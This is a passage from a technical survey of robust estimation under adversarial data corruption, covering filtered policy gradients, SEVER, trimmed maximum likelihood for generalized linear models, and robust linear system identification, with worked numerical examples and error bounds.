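| Coordinatewise median | ε√d | 1 |
| Spectral filter, sub-Gaussian data with known covariance | ε√log(1/ε) | 0.02 |
| Spectral filter, variance at most 1 | √ε | 0.1 |

These errors match the lower bounds for their classes of distributions up to constants. They don't grow with d, but the amount of data needed does. The sub-Gaussian guarantee requires on the order of d/ε² points, or 100 million in the example, and the bounded-variance guarantee requires about d/ε, up to logarithmic factors.

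The filter and its ε√log(1/ε) analysis come from *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016), and *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017) adapts the method for practical use. Many of the proofs require ε to be a small constant. *Robust and Heavy-Tailed Mean Estimation Made Simple, via Regret Minimization* (2020) gives a variant that attains √ε error for any ε below 1/2.

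### An adversary that watches the learner

In their online paper, Zhang and colleagues apply filtering to policy gradients when an adversary may corrupt a fraction ε of the episodes. The adversary knows the MDP and the learning algorithm, and it sees the outcome of each step before deciding whether to change it. Choosing actions at random therefore doesn't protect the learner, although it could in most earlier work on adversarial rewards, where the adversary had to commit before the episode began.

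Their lower bound of ε/(2(1−γ)) uses a single decision. Each of two actions leads either to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every later step or to a state that gives no reward. One action reaches the rewarding state with probability 0.5. The other reaches it with probability (1−ε)/2 in one MDP and (1+ε)/2 in a second MDP, or 0.495 and 0.505 when ε = 0.01. By changing where this action led in about 1% of episodes, the adversary can make either MDP look like the other. The rewarding state is worth about 1/(1−γ), so a wrong choice lowers the expected return by ε/2 times that. With γ = 0.99, the loss is 0.5 out of a possible 100.

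The number of changes the adversary needs is random, and it stays within the budget with probability at least 1/2. When it does, the learner chooses wrongly with probability at least 1/2 in one of the two MDPs. This gives the overall probability of 1/4.

### Natural policy gradient as a series of regressions

Natural policy gradient turns the search for a direction into a linear regression. The policy chooses action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(θᵀφ(s, a)), and Zhang and colleagues assume that every policy's action value is linear in the features φ. Each iteration has three steps:

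1. Run N episodes with the current policy. Each yields the features x of one state-action pair and a noisy estimate y of that pair's action value.
2. Fit y ≈ wᵀx by least squares, with the length of w limited to W.
3. Replace θ with θ + ηw, where η is the step size.

The new θ raises the probability of actions with high fitted values. After T iterations, the learner picks one of the T policies at random and follows it.

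The learner computes y by adding up the rewards after the chosen pair, stopping with probability 1−γ at each step. The random stopping replaces discounting and makes y correct on average but very noisy. The variance of y can reach γ/(1−γ)² + σ²/(1−γ), where σ² bounds the variance of a single reward. With γ = 0.99, the first term is 9,900.

In a corrupted episode, the adversary can choose both x and y, so it controls covariates as well as labels. It can influence the learner only through the regression, however. If e_t is the mean squared error of the fitted action values in iteration t and A is the number of actions, the average suboptimality gap is at most

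(W/(1−γ)) √(2 log A / T) + (1/T) Σ_t √(4Aκe_t/(1−γ)³).

More iterations shrink the first term. The second shows how regression errors turn into bad decisions, and it contains e_t under a square root.

### Ordinary regression against bounded rewards

Zhang and colleagues first leave the regression unchanged and assume that the false rewards lie between 0 and 1, as the means of the true rewards do. The gradient of one record's squared error is −2(y − wᵀx)x. The proof assumes bounded features, labels and weights, so replacing one record changes this gradient by at most 4(W + H), where H is the effective horizon, equal to 1/(1−γ) up to a logarithmic factor. If the adversary corrupts a fraction ε_t of the episodes in iteration t, it moves the average gradient by at most 4(W + H)ε_t.

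The fitted w minimizes the squared error on the corrupted data, so the slope of the squared error on clean data at w is at most about 4(W + H)ε_t, apart from sampling error. Since the true weights are at most 2W away from w, the squared error e_t is at most of order W(W + H)ε_t. The bound on the gap depends on the square root of e_t, which is why it contains √ε_t.

Concentrating the attack on a few iterations does not increase this bound. With ε = 0.01, the adversary can corrupt 1% of the episodes in each iteration, which makes the average of √ε_t equal to 0.1. If it instead corrupts every episode in 1% of the iterations, the average is only 0.01. The gap is therefore at most of order √ε however the adversary distributes the corruption.

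Unmodified natural policy gradient is thus somewhat robust, although the constants are large. With γ = 0.9, two actions, κ = 1 and W = H = 10, the corruption term in the proof is about 2,500√ε. No policy can lose more than 10, so the bound is informative only when ε is below about 0.000016.

### Filtering the regression gradients

If false rewards can be arbitrarily large, one episode can ruin an ordinary regression. Zhang and colleagues' Filtered Policy Gradient (FPG) replaces the least-squares step with SEVER, an algorithm from *Sever* (2018) that applies the spectral filter to gradients:

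1. Fit w to the remaining records.
2. Compute each record's gradient at w and subtract the average gradient.
3. Find the direction in which these centred gradients vary most, and score each record by its squared component in that direction.
4. If the average score is below a fixed threshold, return w. Otherwise, draw a random cut-off between zero and the highest score, drop the records at or above it, and go back to step 1.

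A one-dimensional example shows why gradients reveal the false records. Suppose 1,000 records all have x = 1. The 990 clean ones have y = 5 and the ten false ones have y = −1,000. Least squares gives w = −5.05, where each clean record has a gradient of −20.1 and each false one has a gradient of 1,989.9. The false gradients exactly cancel the clean ones, which would otherwise move w back towards 5, but ten records can cancel 990 only if their gradients are about a hundred times as large. Each false record therefore has a score of nearly 4 million, compared with about 400 for a clean one. With probability 0.9999, the random cut-off removes all ten false records and no clean ones, and the next fit gives w = 5.

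SEVER differs from a filter on fixed points because each removal changes w and therefore every gradient. *Sever* proves that, with probability at least 9/10, the algorithm ends at a point where the true gradient is of order σ√ε, where σ² bounds the variance of the clean gradients, apart from an error due to the fitting routine's limited precision. Zhang and colleagues need a bound on the average error over many regressions, so they redo the proof for other failure probabilities. They also drop the assumption that the noise is independent of the covariates, because returns are noisier from some states than from others.

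A gradient error of order √ε_t, multiplied by the distance W, gives a squared error of order √ε_t. Its square root is ε_t^(1/4), and so the gap is of order ε^(1/4):

| Regression method | False rewards | Gradient error | Squared error | Gap | Gap at ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | Between 0 and 1 | ε | ε | √ε | 0.1 |
| SEVER | Unbounded | √ε | √ε | ε^(1/4) | 0.32 |

The last column ignores all other factors. SEVER also fails if the corrupted fraction in an iteration exceeds some constant c. However, the budget allows this in at most a fraction ε/c of the iterations, and the limit W on the weights caps the damage in each of those iterations.

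### Coverage and an unknown ε

Neither gap depends directly on d, even though corruption of a reward table can cause a loss of dε. This factor is absent because the learner is assumed to be able to start episodes from a reset distribution ν that covers the state-action pairs the optimal policy visits. Each sampled episode begins with a state-action pair from ν and returns that first pair with probability 1−γ. With γ = 0.99, about 1% of the clean regression data therefore come directly from ν, however bad the current policy is.

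The relative condition number κ measures how well ν matches a comparison distribution, which draws states as the optimal policy visits them and chooses actions uniformly. If the match is perfect, κ = 1 in any dimension. In a tabular problem with 50 states and two actions, d = 100. If ν is uniform over all state-action pairs and the optimal policy spends all its time in one state, each of that state's two pairs has weight 0.5 under the comparison distribution but 0.01 under ν, so κ = 50. The bound contains Aκ = 100, which equals d. The bound can therefore still grow with the dimension when the learner doesn't know in advance which states a good policy visits.

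The learner does not need to know ε. It chooses the number of iterations and episodes from a target gap α, and the guarantee is the larger of α and the corruption error. SEVER stops when the variance of the gradients falls to a threshold that depends on the noise in clean data, not on the number of corrupted records. The learner does need bounds on that noise and on κ. The number of episodes in the proof grows like d log d/α⁶, so halving α requires 64 times as many episodes. Offline learners, which cannot collect new data from ν, generally need to know ε.

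### The cost of exploration

Without a reset distribution, the learner must explore to find the states that a good policy visits. Zhang and colleagues adapt PC-PG, a method that builds a collection of policies called a cover and gives bonus rewards for reaching feature directions that the cover has missed. With K policies in the cover, the analysis holds for a policy only if less than about 1/(8K) of its data are corrupted. An adversary that corrupts an average fraction ε of the data per policy can therefore exceed this limit for up to 8K²ε policies.

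For a target gap α, the proof needs K of order d/α³, so the damage is of order d²ε/α⁶. The proof then sets α = ε^(1/7), which gives a gap of order

d²ε^(1/7).

Ignoring constants, this guarantee becomes vacuous when d²ε^(1/7) reaches 1, or at d = ε^(−1/14). For ε = 0.01, this threshold is d = 1.4. With ten features, the guarantee is informative only if ε is below 10⁻¹⁴.

Balancing α against d²ε/α⁶ improves the result somewhat. It gives α = d^(2/7)ε^(1/7), and the bound then becomes vacuous at d = ε^(−1/2), or 10 features for ε = 0.01. Both choices of α depend on ε, so the exploring learner can no longer run without knowing ε, which was its advantage.

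### Tests on simulated robots

Zhang and colleagues also tested filtering with neural networks on six tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which a program learns to control bodies such as a two-legged "half-cheetah" or a humanoid. They compared Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO) with a filtered version. TRPO is a close relative of natural policy gradient that limits how much the policy changes at each update. The adversary corrupted 1% of episodes by reversing the sign of all rewards and multiplying them by a factor. For each algorithm, Zhang and colleagues tried powers of two from 1 to 64 as the factor and used the most harmful one. They ran every experiment with three random seeds.

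An attack with a factor of 64 made TRPO fail completely on all six tasks. The filtered version performed about as well as unattacked TRPO, with or without the attack. On the humanoid task, TRPO still learned well when the factor was 4 or less, which fits the result on bounded rewards. The filter caught a larger share of the false data as the factor grew.

In a separate demonstration with a factor of 100, a half-cheetah trained with TRPO learned to run backwards. This happened because the reward signal, averaged over all episodes, was 0.99 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 times the true signal, and so had the wrong sign. With a factor of 64, the average is still 0.35 times the true signal, so TRPO's failure there is presumably due largely to the noise that a few huge rewards add.

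The version tested differs from the one in the theorem. It removes the highest-scoring time steps in four rounds, a fixed share each round and 2ε of the data in total, so it needs an upper bound on ε. *Sever* recommends a similar shortcut in practice. The attack was easy for a filter to detect because it used very large rewards. The tests do not show how the method would perform against an adversary who changed next states or kept the false gradients just below the filter's removal threshold. Zhang and colleagues describe finding the optimal attack on a deep reinforcement learner as an open problem.

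### Narrowing the gap between ε^(1/4) and ε

Zhang and colleagues ask what the best possible rate is between their upper bound of ε^(1/4) and their lower bound of ε. No algorithm can reach ε when rewards have only finite variance, which their result on unbounded corruption allows. This is because an adversary can erase rare large rewards and so hide a difference of order √ε between the mean rewards of two actions, as in the lower bound for trimmed means. The remaining question in this setting is whether an algorithm can improve ε^(1/4) to √ε.

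Later work on Q-learning comes closer to these limits. Q-learning keeps a table of action values and repeatedly moves each entry towards the observed reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. Maity and Mitra (2024), in *Robust Q-Learning under Corrupted Rewards*, prove that corrupting a small fraction of the rewards can make Q-learning's error arbitrarily large. Their alternative uses past rewards to estimate each update robustly. It works in the synchronous setting, where every state-action pair receives a new sample in every round.

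Their abstract gives a corruption error of O(ε) and says the results hold for rewards with infinite support, as long as the second moments are bounded. These two claims cannot both hold in full, because *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) proves a lower bound of order √ε for rewards with finite variance, even in a synchronous setting and under the weaker Huber contamination. For such rewards, √ε is the right benchmark, and an error of order ε requires stronger assumptions, such as bounded rewards.

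The 2025 paper also treats the asynchronous case, in which the learner follows one trajectory and updates only the state-action pair it has just visited. *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026) extends the problem to corrupted states. It applies a trimmed mean to batches of samples, adjusted to allow for a random number of corrupted samples, and gives a separate estimator and error bound for variables that lie in a known interval. The paper assumes Huber contamination, so its adversary cannot save its corruption budget for one rare state-action pair or react to what the learner does, and is therefore considerably weaker than the adversary of Zhang and colleagues.

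For policy gradients with linear features, stronger coverage would also improve the rate. If the data in every iteration satisfy uniform coverage with smallest eigenvalue ξ, a gradient error of g implies a squared error of at most g²/(4ξ), rather than one proportional to g. SEVER's gradient error of order √ε then gives a squared error of order ε/ξ and a gap of order √(ε/ξ). But ξ is at most 1/d, so the bound depends on the dimension again. Ignoring constants, the new bound is smaller than ε^(1/4) only if ε < ξ². With 100 features and ideal data (ξ = 1/100), this requires fewer than one corrupted episode in 10,000.

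## Trimmed maximum likelihood for regression models

Unlike SEVER, which drops records with outlying gradients, trimmed maximum likelihood drops the records that are least probable under the fitted model, then refits the model to the rest. Trimmed maximum likelihood needs stronger assumptions, mainly that covariates and noise rarely take extreme values, but its error shrinks almost in proportion to ε rather than √ε. It also works when the labels are counts or yes/no answers.

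### Generalized linear models

A generalized linear model predicts a label y from a covariate vector x through a single number u = wᵀx, where w holds d unknown weights. The probability (or density) of y is

f(y | u) = c(y) exp(yu − b(u)).

The function b determines the model. Its first derivative b′(u) is the mean of y, and its second derivative b″(u) is the variance. The factor c(y) does not depend on w.

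| Model | Label y | b(u) | Mean of y | Variance of y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, noise variance 1 | Any number | u²/2 | u | 1 |
| Poisson | A count | eᵘ | eᵘ | eᵘ |
| Binomial, m trials | Successes out of m | m log(1 + eᵘ) | mp, with p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ) | mp(1 − p) |

Logistic regression is the binomial model with m = 1. If x describes a patient and a treatment, a Gaussian model could predict blood pressure, a Poisson model the number of seizures in a month, and a logistic model whether the patient recovers.

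Maximum likelihood chooses the w that makes the recorded labels most probable. Equivalently, it minimizes the sum of the records' scores, where a record's score is −log f(y | wᵀx). For Gaussian labels, the score is the squared residual (y − wᵀx)² divided by 2σ², plus a constant, so this is least squares. In a Poisson model with mean 4, a count of 4 has a score of 1.6 and a count of 20 has a score of 18.6. Since a score can be arbitrarily large, a single false label can pull w arbitrarily far from its true value.

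### The trimmed objective

The trimmed estimator chooses the weights together with a subset Ŝ of the records:

minimize Σ_{i∈Ŝ} −log f(y_i | wᵀx_i) over w and Ŝ, with |Ŝ| = (1−ε)N.

For Gaussian labels, trimmed maximum likelihood is least trimmed squares, which Rousseeuw proposed in 1984. According to *Least trimmed squares regression with missing values and cellwise outliers* (2026), a typical choice is to keep 75% of the records so that the fit can withstand up to 25% outliers. The bibliography of *New algorithms for computing the least trimmed squares estimator* (2022) lists a 1993 paper that uses a trimmed likelihood to estimate the location and scale of a normal distribution.

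Finding the best subset is the hard part, because there are about 2.6 × 10²³ subsets to choose from when N = 1,000 and ε = 0.01. *BSA* (Klouda, 2010) gives an exact algorithm for least trimmed squares, but most users settle for an approximation. If w is fixed, the best subset consists of the records with the lowest scores, which can be found by sorting. If the subset is fixed, the best w is an ordinary maximum likelihood fit, which is a convex problem. The usual method alternates between these two steps, but it may stop at a solution that is not the best overall.

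Another formulation gives each record a weight between 0 and 1 and requires the weights to add up to the number of records to keep. The objective is linear in these weights, so some optimal solution uses only zeros and ones. *Disciplined Nonlinear Programming* (2026) fits a trimmed logistic regression in this form to images of the digits 0 and 1, some of them corrupted, and keeps 95% of the total weight. Every corrupted image received a weight of zero, and the fitted model classified 98.4% of 2,000 test images correctly.

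### The alternating algorithm

The strongest guarantees for the alternating method come from Awasthi, Kong and colleagues (2022), in *Trimmed Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Robust Learning in Generalized Linear Models*. Their algorithm takes the data, ε, a tolerance τ and a limit W on the length of w:

1. Discard for good the εN records whose labels are largest in absolute value.
2. Set w = 0.
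3. Score every remaining record at the current w and keep the (1−2ε)N records with the lowest scores.
4. Find the w′ of length at most W that maximizes the likelihood of the kept records.
5. If w′ lowers the kept records' total score, divided by N, by less than τ, return w. Otherwise, replace w with w′ and go back to step 3.

The pruning in step 1 limits how large any surviving label can be. This keeps the total score at w = 0 small, and in a Poisson model it also stops the adversary from using enormous counts. Step 3 reconsiders every record that survived the pruning, so a clean record that the algorithm drops in one round can return in the next. (The paper's prose gives the size of the kept set as (1−ε)N, but its listing has (1−2ε)N.)

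Steps 3 and 4 never raise the total score, and every round but the last lowers it by at least τN, so the algorithm must stop. For Gaussian labels, Awasthi and colleagues set τ = ε² and W = ∞. The number of rounds is then at most of order 1/ε² when σ = 1, or 10,000 for ε = 0.01. Poisson regression needs a much smaller tolerance, ε²/(dN), which raises the limit to dN/ε², or 10¹⁰ with ten features, 100,000 records and the same ε. These are worst-case limits, and the method's popularity suggests that it usually stops much sooner.

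A small example shows the trimming at work. The points (1, 2.1), (2, 3.9), (3, 6.0) and (4, 8.1) lie close to a line through the origin, and least squares gives it a slope of

w = Σxy/Σx² = 60.3/30 = 2.01.

Suppose an adversary adds (5, −10), a point with a false label. The slope falls to 10.3/55, or 0.19. At this slope, the residuals of the clean points are 1.9, 3.5, 5.4 and 7.4, and the residual of the false point is −10.9. A simple loop fits all the points, drops the one with the largest absolute residual and fits again. Here it drops the false point and recovers the slope of 2.01. In the next round, the false point's residual is −20, so it stays out.

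The full algorithm with ε = 0.2 would remove (5, −10) in step 1, because its label has the largest absolute value. It would then keep three of the four clean points and return a slope of 1.99.

### Guarantees for false labels

Awasthi and colleagues first consider an adversary that inspects the data and replaces any εN labels but leaves the covariates alone. They assume that the clean records are independent and that the covariates are sub-Gaussian with mean zero. For simplicity, they also assume variance 1 in every direction. The error ‖ŵ − w*‖, where w* is the true weight vector, is then the root-mean-square error in u over the data distribution. With high probability, it is at most of the following order:

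| Model | Error | Value at ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | σε log(1/ε) | 0.046σ |
| Poisson | ε exp(√log(1/ε)) | 0.086 |
| Logistic | ε log(1/ε) | 0.046 |
| Binomial, m trials | ε√(log(m/ε) log(1/ε)/m) | 0.0065 for m = 100 |
| Variance b″ between two positive constants | ε log(1/ε) | 0.046 |

No estimator can achieve an error below order ε against this adversary (σε for Gaussian labels), so the bounds are optimal up to factors that grow more slowly than any power of 1/ε. Earlier analyses of the alternating method for Gaussian labels gave error bounds of order σ√ε, or of order σ, which does not shrink as ε falls.

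Ignoring constants is riskier for the Poisson bound than for the others, because the full proof has an unspecified constant inside the exponential. If this constant is 2, the bound at ε = 0.01 is 0.73 instead of 0.086. The Poisson theorem also requires the learner to run the algorithm with twice the true ε.

The error bound does not depend on the dimension d, but the number of records N must be at least of order d/ε², which is a million for d = 100 and ε = 0.01. The Poisson and binomial theorems also require w* to have bounded length, because the data contain little information about w* when nearly every label is certain in advance.

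Like the trimmed mean of zeros and ones, a trimmed fit can be biased even when all the data are clean. If a logistic model has only a constant covariate and 600 of 1,000 labels are 1, a learner that trims 100 records will drop 100 zeros and estimate a success probability of 0.67 instead of 0.6. This bias is of order ε, which is within the guarantees.

The ε lower bound depends on the adversary's freedom to choose which labels to replace. Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response*, study a weaker adversary, who gets to replace each label with probability ε, whatever the covariates are. The false label may still depend on x. With Gaussian covariates, the best possible corruption error is then of order

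σε/√log(Nε²/d + e),

which goes to zero as N grows, even if ε stays fixed. Their estimator for a single covariate uses only records with large x, since an error of a given size in y changes the slope less when x is large. The gain is modest: for d = 1, ε = 0.01 and a million records, the error falls by a factor of about two. In high dimensions, the optimal estimator must also search over all directions. Diakonikolas and colleagues give evidence that no polynomial-time algorithm can beat σε there, so trimmed maximum likelihood loses little in practice by ignoring this possibility.

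### Why the algorithm ends near the truth

The proof first shows that the algorithm stops only at an approximate stationary point, where moving w towards w* would barely improve the likelihood of the kept records. It then shows that every such point is close to w*, so the algorithm doesn't need to find the best subset.

In a generalized linear model, the gradient of one record's log-likelihood is (y − b′(wᵀx))x. Let Δ be the slope of the kept records' log-likelihood, divided by N, in the direction from the current w to w*. If the curvature in that direction is at most C, a step of length Δ/(2C) towards w* improves the log-likelihood by at least Δ²/(4C). The algorithm stops only when the best available improvement is below τ. When w has no length limit, this implies

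Δ ≤ 2√(Cτ),

which is of order ε for τ = ε² and constant C.

The curvature of a Poisson model grows like eᵘ, which has no upper limit and is also the model's predicted count. If the curvature at w is extremely large, the model predicts counts far above the recorded ones, so the slope towards w* must also be steep. The algorithm could then still improve the fit by more than τ, so it would not have stopped.

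The second step assumes Gaussian labels and a kept set of (1−ε)N records. Let D = ‖ŵ − w*‖ be the error and let L = ε log(1/ε). At a stationary point, the pull of the kept clean records towards w* exceeds the opposing pull of the kept false records by at most a term of order σεD.

A clean record's residual is its noise plus (w* − ŵ)ᵀx. The second part produces a pull of about D². The noise would average out over all the clean records, but the algorithm keeps only some of them, and which ones it keeps may depend on the noise. The proof handles this with resilience, the property that removing any εN points from a large sample of a thin-tailed distribution barely changes the average. For sub-Gaussian points, the change is at most of order ε√log(1/ε). For the pull, the change can be of order L, because the pull involves the product of noise and covariates, which has heavier tails. The clean records'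 pull is therefore at least D² minus terms of order σLD and LD².

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the false records' pull is at most the product of two factors:

√( (1/N) Σ (y − ŵᵀx)² ) × √( (1/N) Σ ((w* − ŵ)ᵀx)² ),

where both sums run over the kept false records. Trimming controls the first factor. The kept set has the lowest possible total score, so the kept false records have no larger a total squared residual than the clean records that the algorithm left out. Otherwise, swapping the two groups would give a better set. There are at most εN left-out clean records, and by resilience their squared residuals, divided by N, sum to at most order (σ² + D²)L. The second factor involves only covariates, which the adversary has not touched. By resilience again, it is at most of order D√L. Putting everything together gives, for some constant c,

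D² ≤ cL(σD + D²).

If ε is small enough that cL is below 1/2, this implies D ≤ 2cσL, which is the bound of order σε log(1/ε).

The other models need different tail estimates. Poisson labels have much heavier tails than Gaussian ones. Under the assumptions of the theorem, a bound that uses the k-th moment gives an error of about ε · exp(log(1/ε)/k + Ck). Increasing k shrinks the first term in the exponent but increases the second. Choosing k = √log(1/ε) balances them, which gives the factor exp(√log(1/ε)).

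The general theorem also limits the factor c(y) in the density. Without this limit, a label value could have an enormous density under the model. An adversary could give all the false records this label, and trimming would never remove them because their scores would be so low.

### False covariates

Suppose the adversary adds (20, 0) to the four clean points instead of (5, −10). A point on the line at x = 20 would have a label of about 40. Least squares gives a slope of 60.3/430, or 0.14. At this slope, the false point's residual is only −2.8, while the clean point (4, 8.1) has a residual of 7.5. The simple loop therefore drops (4, 8.1) and refits, which gives a slope of 27.9/414, or about 0.07. Because (4, 8.1) still has the largest residual, the loop stops.

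The loop fails because of its starting point, not because of the trimmed objective. Dropping (20, 0) leaves a total squared residual of 0.03, compared with 54 for the set that the loop keeps, so the global optimum is the correct slope of 2.01. The loop would have found it from any starting slope above 0.34, but it started from a fit that the false point had already distorted. The full algorithm does even worse, returning a slope of 0.02 after its initial pruning permanently removes (4, 8.1), the point with the largest label.

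The false point (20, 0) has high leverage, meaning that its extreme covariate gives it a large influence on the fit. It contributes 400 to the sum of x², while the four clean points together contribute 30, so even a small residual at that point strongly affects the fit. In the proof, the bound on the second factor fails when the data include such points.

Pensia, Jog and Loh (2020), in *Robust regression with covariate filtering*, propose a remedy that works with several classical estimators: first filter the covariates without looking at the labels, then run the estimator on what remains. In the example, filtering on x would remove (20, 0), and a fit to the remaining points would give 2.01. Awasthi and colleagues adopt this approach for all their models:

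1. Replace every x with Σ^(−1/2)x, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the clean covariates, so that clean data have variance 1 in every direction.
2. Run a spectral filter on the transformed covariates.
3. Run the alternating algorithm on the remaining records.

After filtering, no small group of records has a large total squared component in any direction. This restores the bound on the second factor, so the error rates are the same as for false labels alone. The filter can leave false covariates in place as long as they are not extreme.

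For Gaussian labels, Pensia and colleagues had already analysed the same procedure, but their result implied a weaker error bound of σ√ε. They also considered Huber regression, which penalizes small residuals quadratically and large ones linearly. With Gaussian covariates of known covariance, filtering followed by Huber regression has an error of order σε√log(1/ε), slightly better than the bound for trimming. It is also more robust to heavy-tailed noise. For noise with a bounded fourth moment, their bound for filtered least trimmed squares is of order ε^(1/4), although a further robust averaging step can improve it.

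Instead of trimming, Kang and Kang (2026), in *Robust and Sparse Generalized Linear Models for High-Dimensional Data*, fit the model by minimizing the maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of the distance between two distributions. In simulations with linear and logistic regression, their method was competitive with existing robust estimators and did particularly well with high-leverage points.

### The price of an unknown covariance

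The filter requires Σ because it detects corruption through excess variance. Without Σ, the learner can't tell whether unusually wide variation in some direction comes from an adversary or from the clean covariates. If only the labels are corrupted, the learner doesn't need Σ. Awasthi and colleagues show that the algorithm then works for a general covariance without transforming the data, provided that the error is measured as √((ŵ − w*)ᵀΣ(ŵ − w*)), which is again the root-mean-square error in u.

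A learner with enough data can estimate Σ robustly and then proceed as if it were known. Adil, Błasiok and colleagues (2026), in *On efficient robust regression with subquadratic samples*, compare the options for Gaussian covariates and a linear model. Several of them depend on the condition number of Σ, which is the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue. This is a property of the data alone, unlike the relative condition number κ, which compares the data with a policy. Up to logarithmic factors:

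| Approach | Records needed | Error | Restriction on ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known Σ | d/ε² | σε log(1/ε) | Small constant |
| Unknown Σ, estimated robustly | d²/ε² | σε log(1/ε) | Small constant |
| Unknown Σ, fast algorithm of Adil and colleagues | d/ε⁴ | σ√(ε · condition number) | At most about 1/(condition number) |

Adil and colleagues also give evidence that this trade-off is unavoidable. They consider statistical query algorithms, a broad class that uses data only through approximate averages, and show that an efficient algorithm of this kind needs on the order of d² records to improve on the error in the last row. (The exact bound also depends on ε and the condition number.)

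The number of records their algorithm needs grows more slowly with dimension than for robust covariance estimation, but it rises steeply as ε shrinks. For d = 100 and ε = 0.01, their algorithm needs 10¹⁰ records, ignoring constants, while robust covariance estimation needs 10⁸. Their algorithm needs fewer records only when d exceeds 1/ε², which is 10,000 in this case.

The condition number can easily be large in reinforcement learning, since a policy that repeats the same few actions produces features that barely vary in some directions. If features have length at most 1 and the data satisfy uniform coverage, the condition number is at most 1/ξ. With ξ = 0.01, it could be 100, which would make the bound in the last row of the table too weak to be useful at ε = 0.01. Even when Σ is known, poor coverage matters if the learner needs accurate weights rather than just accurate predictions on the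 data distribution. Converting the root-mean-square error into ‖ŵ − w*‖ can multiply it by 1/√ξ, which is 10 in this example and at least √d in general.

### Which reward and transition models fit

If rewards are linear in the features with Gaussian noise, r = φ(s, a)ᵀθ + ε, they follow a Gaussian regression model with covariates φ(s, a) and weights θ. If the adversary can change recorded rewards but not states or actions, only the labels can be corrupted and no filter is needed. Rewards of 0 or 1 fit a logistic model if the log-odds of a reward of 1 are linear in the features. Preference data also fit a logistic model under the common assumption that the log-odds of preferring one trajectory to another are linear in the difference between their features.

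Among transition models, the best match is linear-Gaussian dynamics, in which

s′ = As + Ba + noise

for unknown matrices A and B. Each coordinate of s′ is then a Gaussian regression on the state and action. Poisson regression could model a queue's new arrivals, and logistic regression could model whether a machine breaks down at the next step.

The transitions of a linear MDP do not follow a generalized linear model, because their probabilities φ(s, a)ᵀμ(s′) are linear in the features, whereas a generalized linear model has the linear term inside an exponential. A softmax model with several possible next states is closer to a generalized linear model, but it needs a separate weight vector for each next state, and the theorems cover only models with a single weight vector u.

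The theory is further from covering neural networks, because the refitting step is no longer convex and the learner may not find the best weights even for a fixed subset. *Robustness Quantification of Tail-trimming Effects for Interval CVaR Based Nonlinear Regression* (2026) analyses the robustness of a trimmed estimator for nonlinear regression with unbounded covariates, labels and parameters, but not how well an alternating algorithm approximates that estimator.

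If the model is misspecified, trimming may remove clean records before corrupted ones. For example, if the true reward is curved and the learner fits a straight line, clean records in the curved part have large residuals. In transition data, the records removed this way may be rare but important.

### Trajectories as regression data

The theorems assume independent records, but the steps of a trajectory are not independent. In linear-Gaussian dynamics, each state is the label of one transition and a covariate of the next. If the log stores each state once, an adversary who changes one state gives one transition a false label and the next a false covariate, and trimming alone cannot handle false covariates. Corrupting a fraction ε of the states can therefore corrupt a fraction 2ε of the transitions.

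Ruwanpathirana and Tyagi (2026), in *RobustLDS*, adapt least trimmed squares to this problem for a single trajectory of T states without actions. They give each state an indicator z_t, equal to 1 if the learner keeps the state and 0 otherwise, and minimize

Σ_t z_t z_{t+1} ‖s_{t+1} − As_t‖²

subject to keeping (1−ε)T states. A transition then counts only if the learner keeps both of its states. The product of indicators makes choosing the subset harder than sorting, so they try several approximations, each of which alternates with refitting A.

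The experiments comparing these methods used simulated systems with 50 state variables, trajectories of up to 800 steps, and very large random outliers in up to 10% of the states. Ordinary least squares was among the worst methods throughout. With 10% of the states corrupted, the most accurate method was a trimmed one that uses separate variables for states and transitions.

Their theorem, however, covers a different estimator, which adds an explicit correction to each transition and penalizes the size of the corrections. It assumes a stable system and an adversary that chooses which time steps to corrupt before seeing the data. For a sparse matrix A, the corruption error, summed over all entries, is of order √(dε) up to logarithmic factors, where d is the number of state variables. With d = 50 and ε = 0.02, this bound is 1, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Ruwanpathirana and Tyagi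 expect that the error in A could shrink in proportion to ε instead of √ε, but leave the proof to future work. They also explain that the more sophisticated filters for independent data are hard to extend to dependent data, because the concentration arguments behind them no longer hold.

Independence is easier to justify when the learner has many trajectories and treats each one as a single sample. Kanakeri and Mitra (2025), in *Outlier-Robust Linear System Identification Under Heavy-tailed Noise*, compute several rough estimates of the dynamics from independent trajectories and combine them with tools from robust statistics. They assume only that the noise has a finite fourth moment. Ruwanpathirana and Tyagi report that the method also recovers the dynamics up to a small error when a strong adversary corrupts an ε-fraction of the trajectories. The method cannot help if the adversary changes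 one step in every trajectory.

The covariates are a second difficulty, even if the records are independent. In a reward table with d = 100 equally common state-action pairs, rewards between 0 and 1, and ε = 0.01, the concentration attack can cause an error of up to 1 in one entry, and so a root-mean-square error of up to √(1/100) = 0.1 over the data. In general, this attack can cause an error of ε√d, while the bounds for trimmed maximum likelihood do not grow with d. The two results are compatible because one-hot features are far from sub-Gaussian. After rescaling to variance 1, each coordinate is √d = 10 in one record out of 100 and zero in the rest, whereas a Gaussian coordinate would almost never reach 10. When a feature is active in only a few states, the adversary can attack the small group of records that determine its weight. Gaussian covariates leave no such group because they spread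 the information about every weight over all the records.

The learner must also know ε or an upper bound on it. An overestimate is safe as long as it is still small, but the error bound then depends on the overestimate. If the learner underestimates ε, the data may contain more false records than the algorithm can remove, and a single remaining label can be arbitrarily large.

*Reduced Cost Influence Functions for Predict-then-Optimize under Noisy Data* (2026) shows how much the performance of trimming depends on the kind of corruption, even when ε is known exactly. In its experiments, a regression predicts quantities that an optimization program then uses to make a decision. When the corrupted labels contained Gaussian noise, a trimmed fit given the true corruption rate beat every other method, including the paper's own. When the corrupted labels were instead shifted by a similar amount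 in the direction most likely to change the decision, the paper's method beat the trimmed fit. That method weights records by their effect on decisions, but it requires clean validation data.

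## Offline value iteration with robust regression

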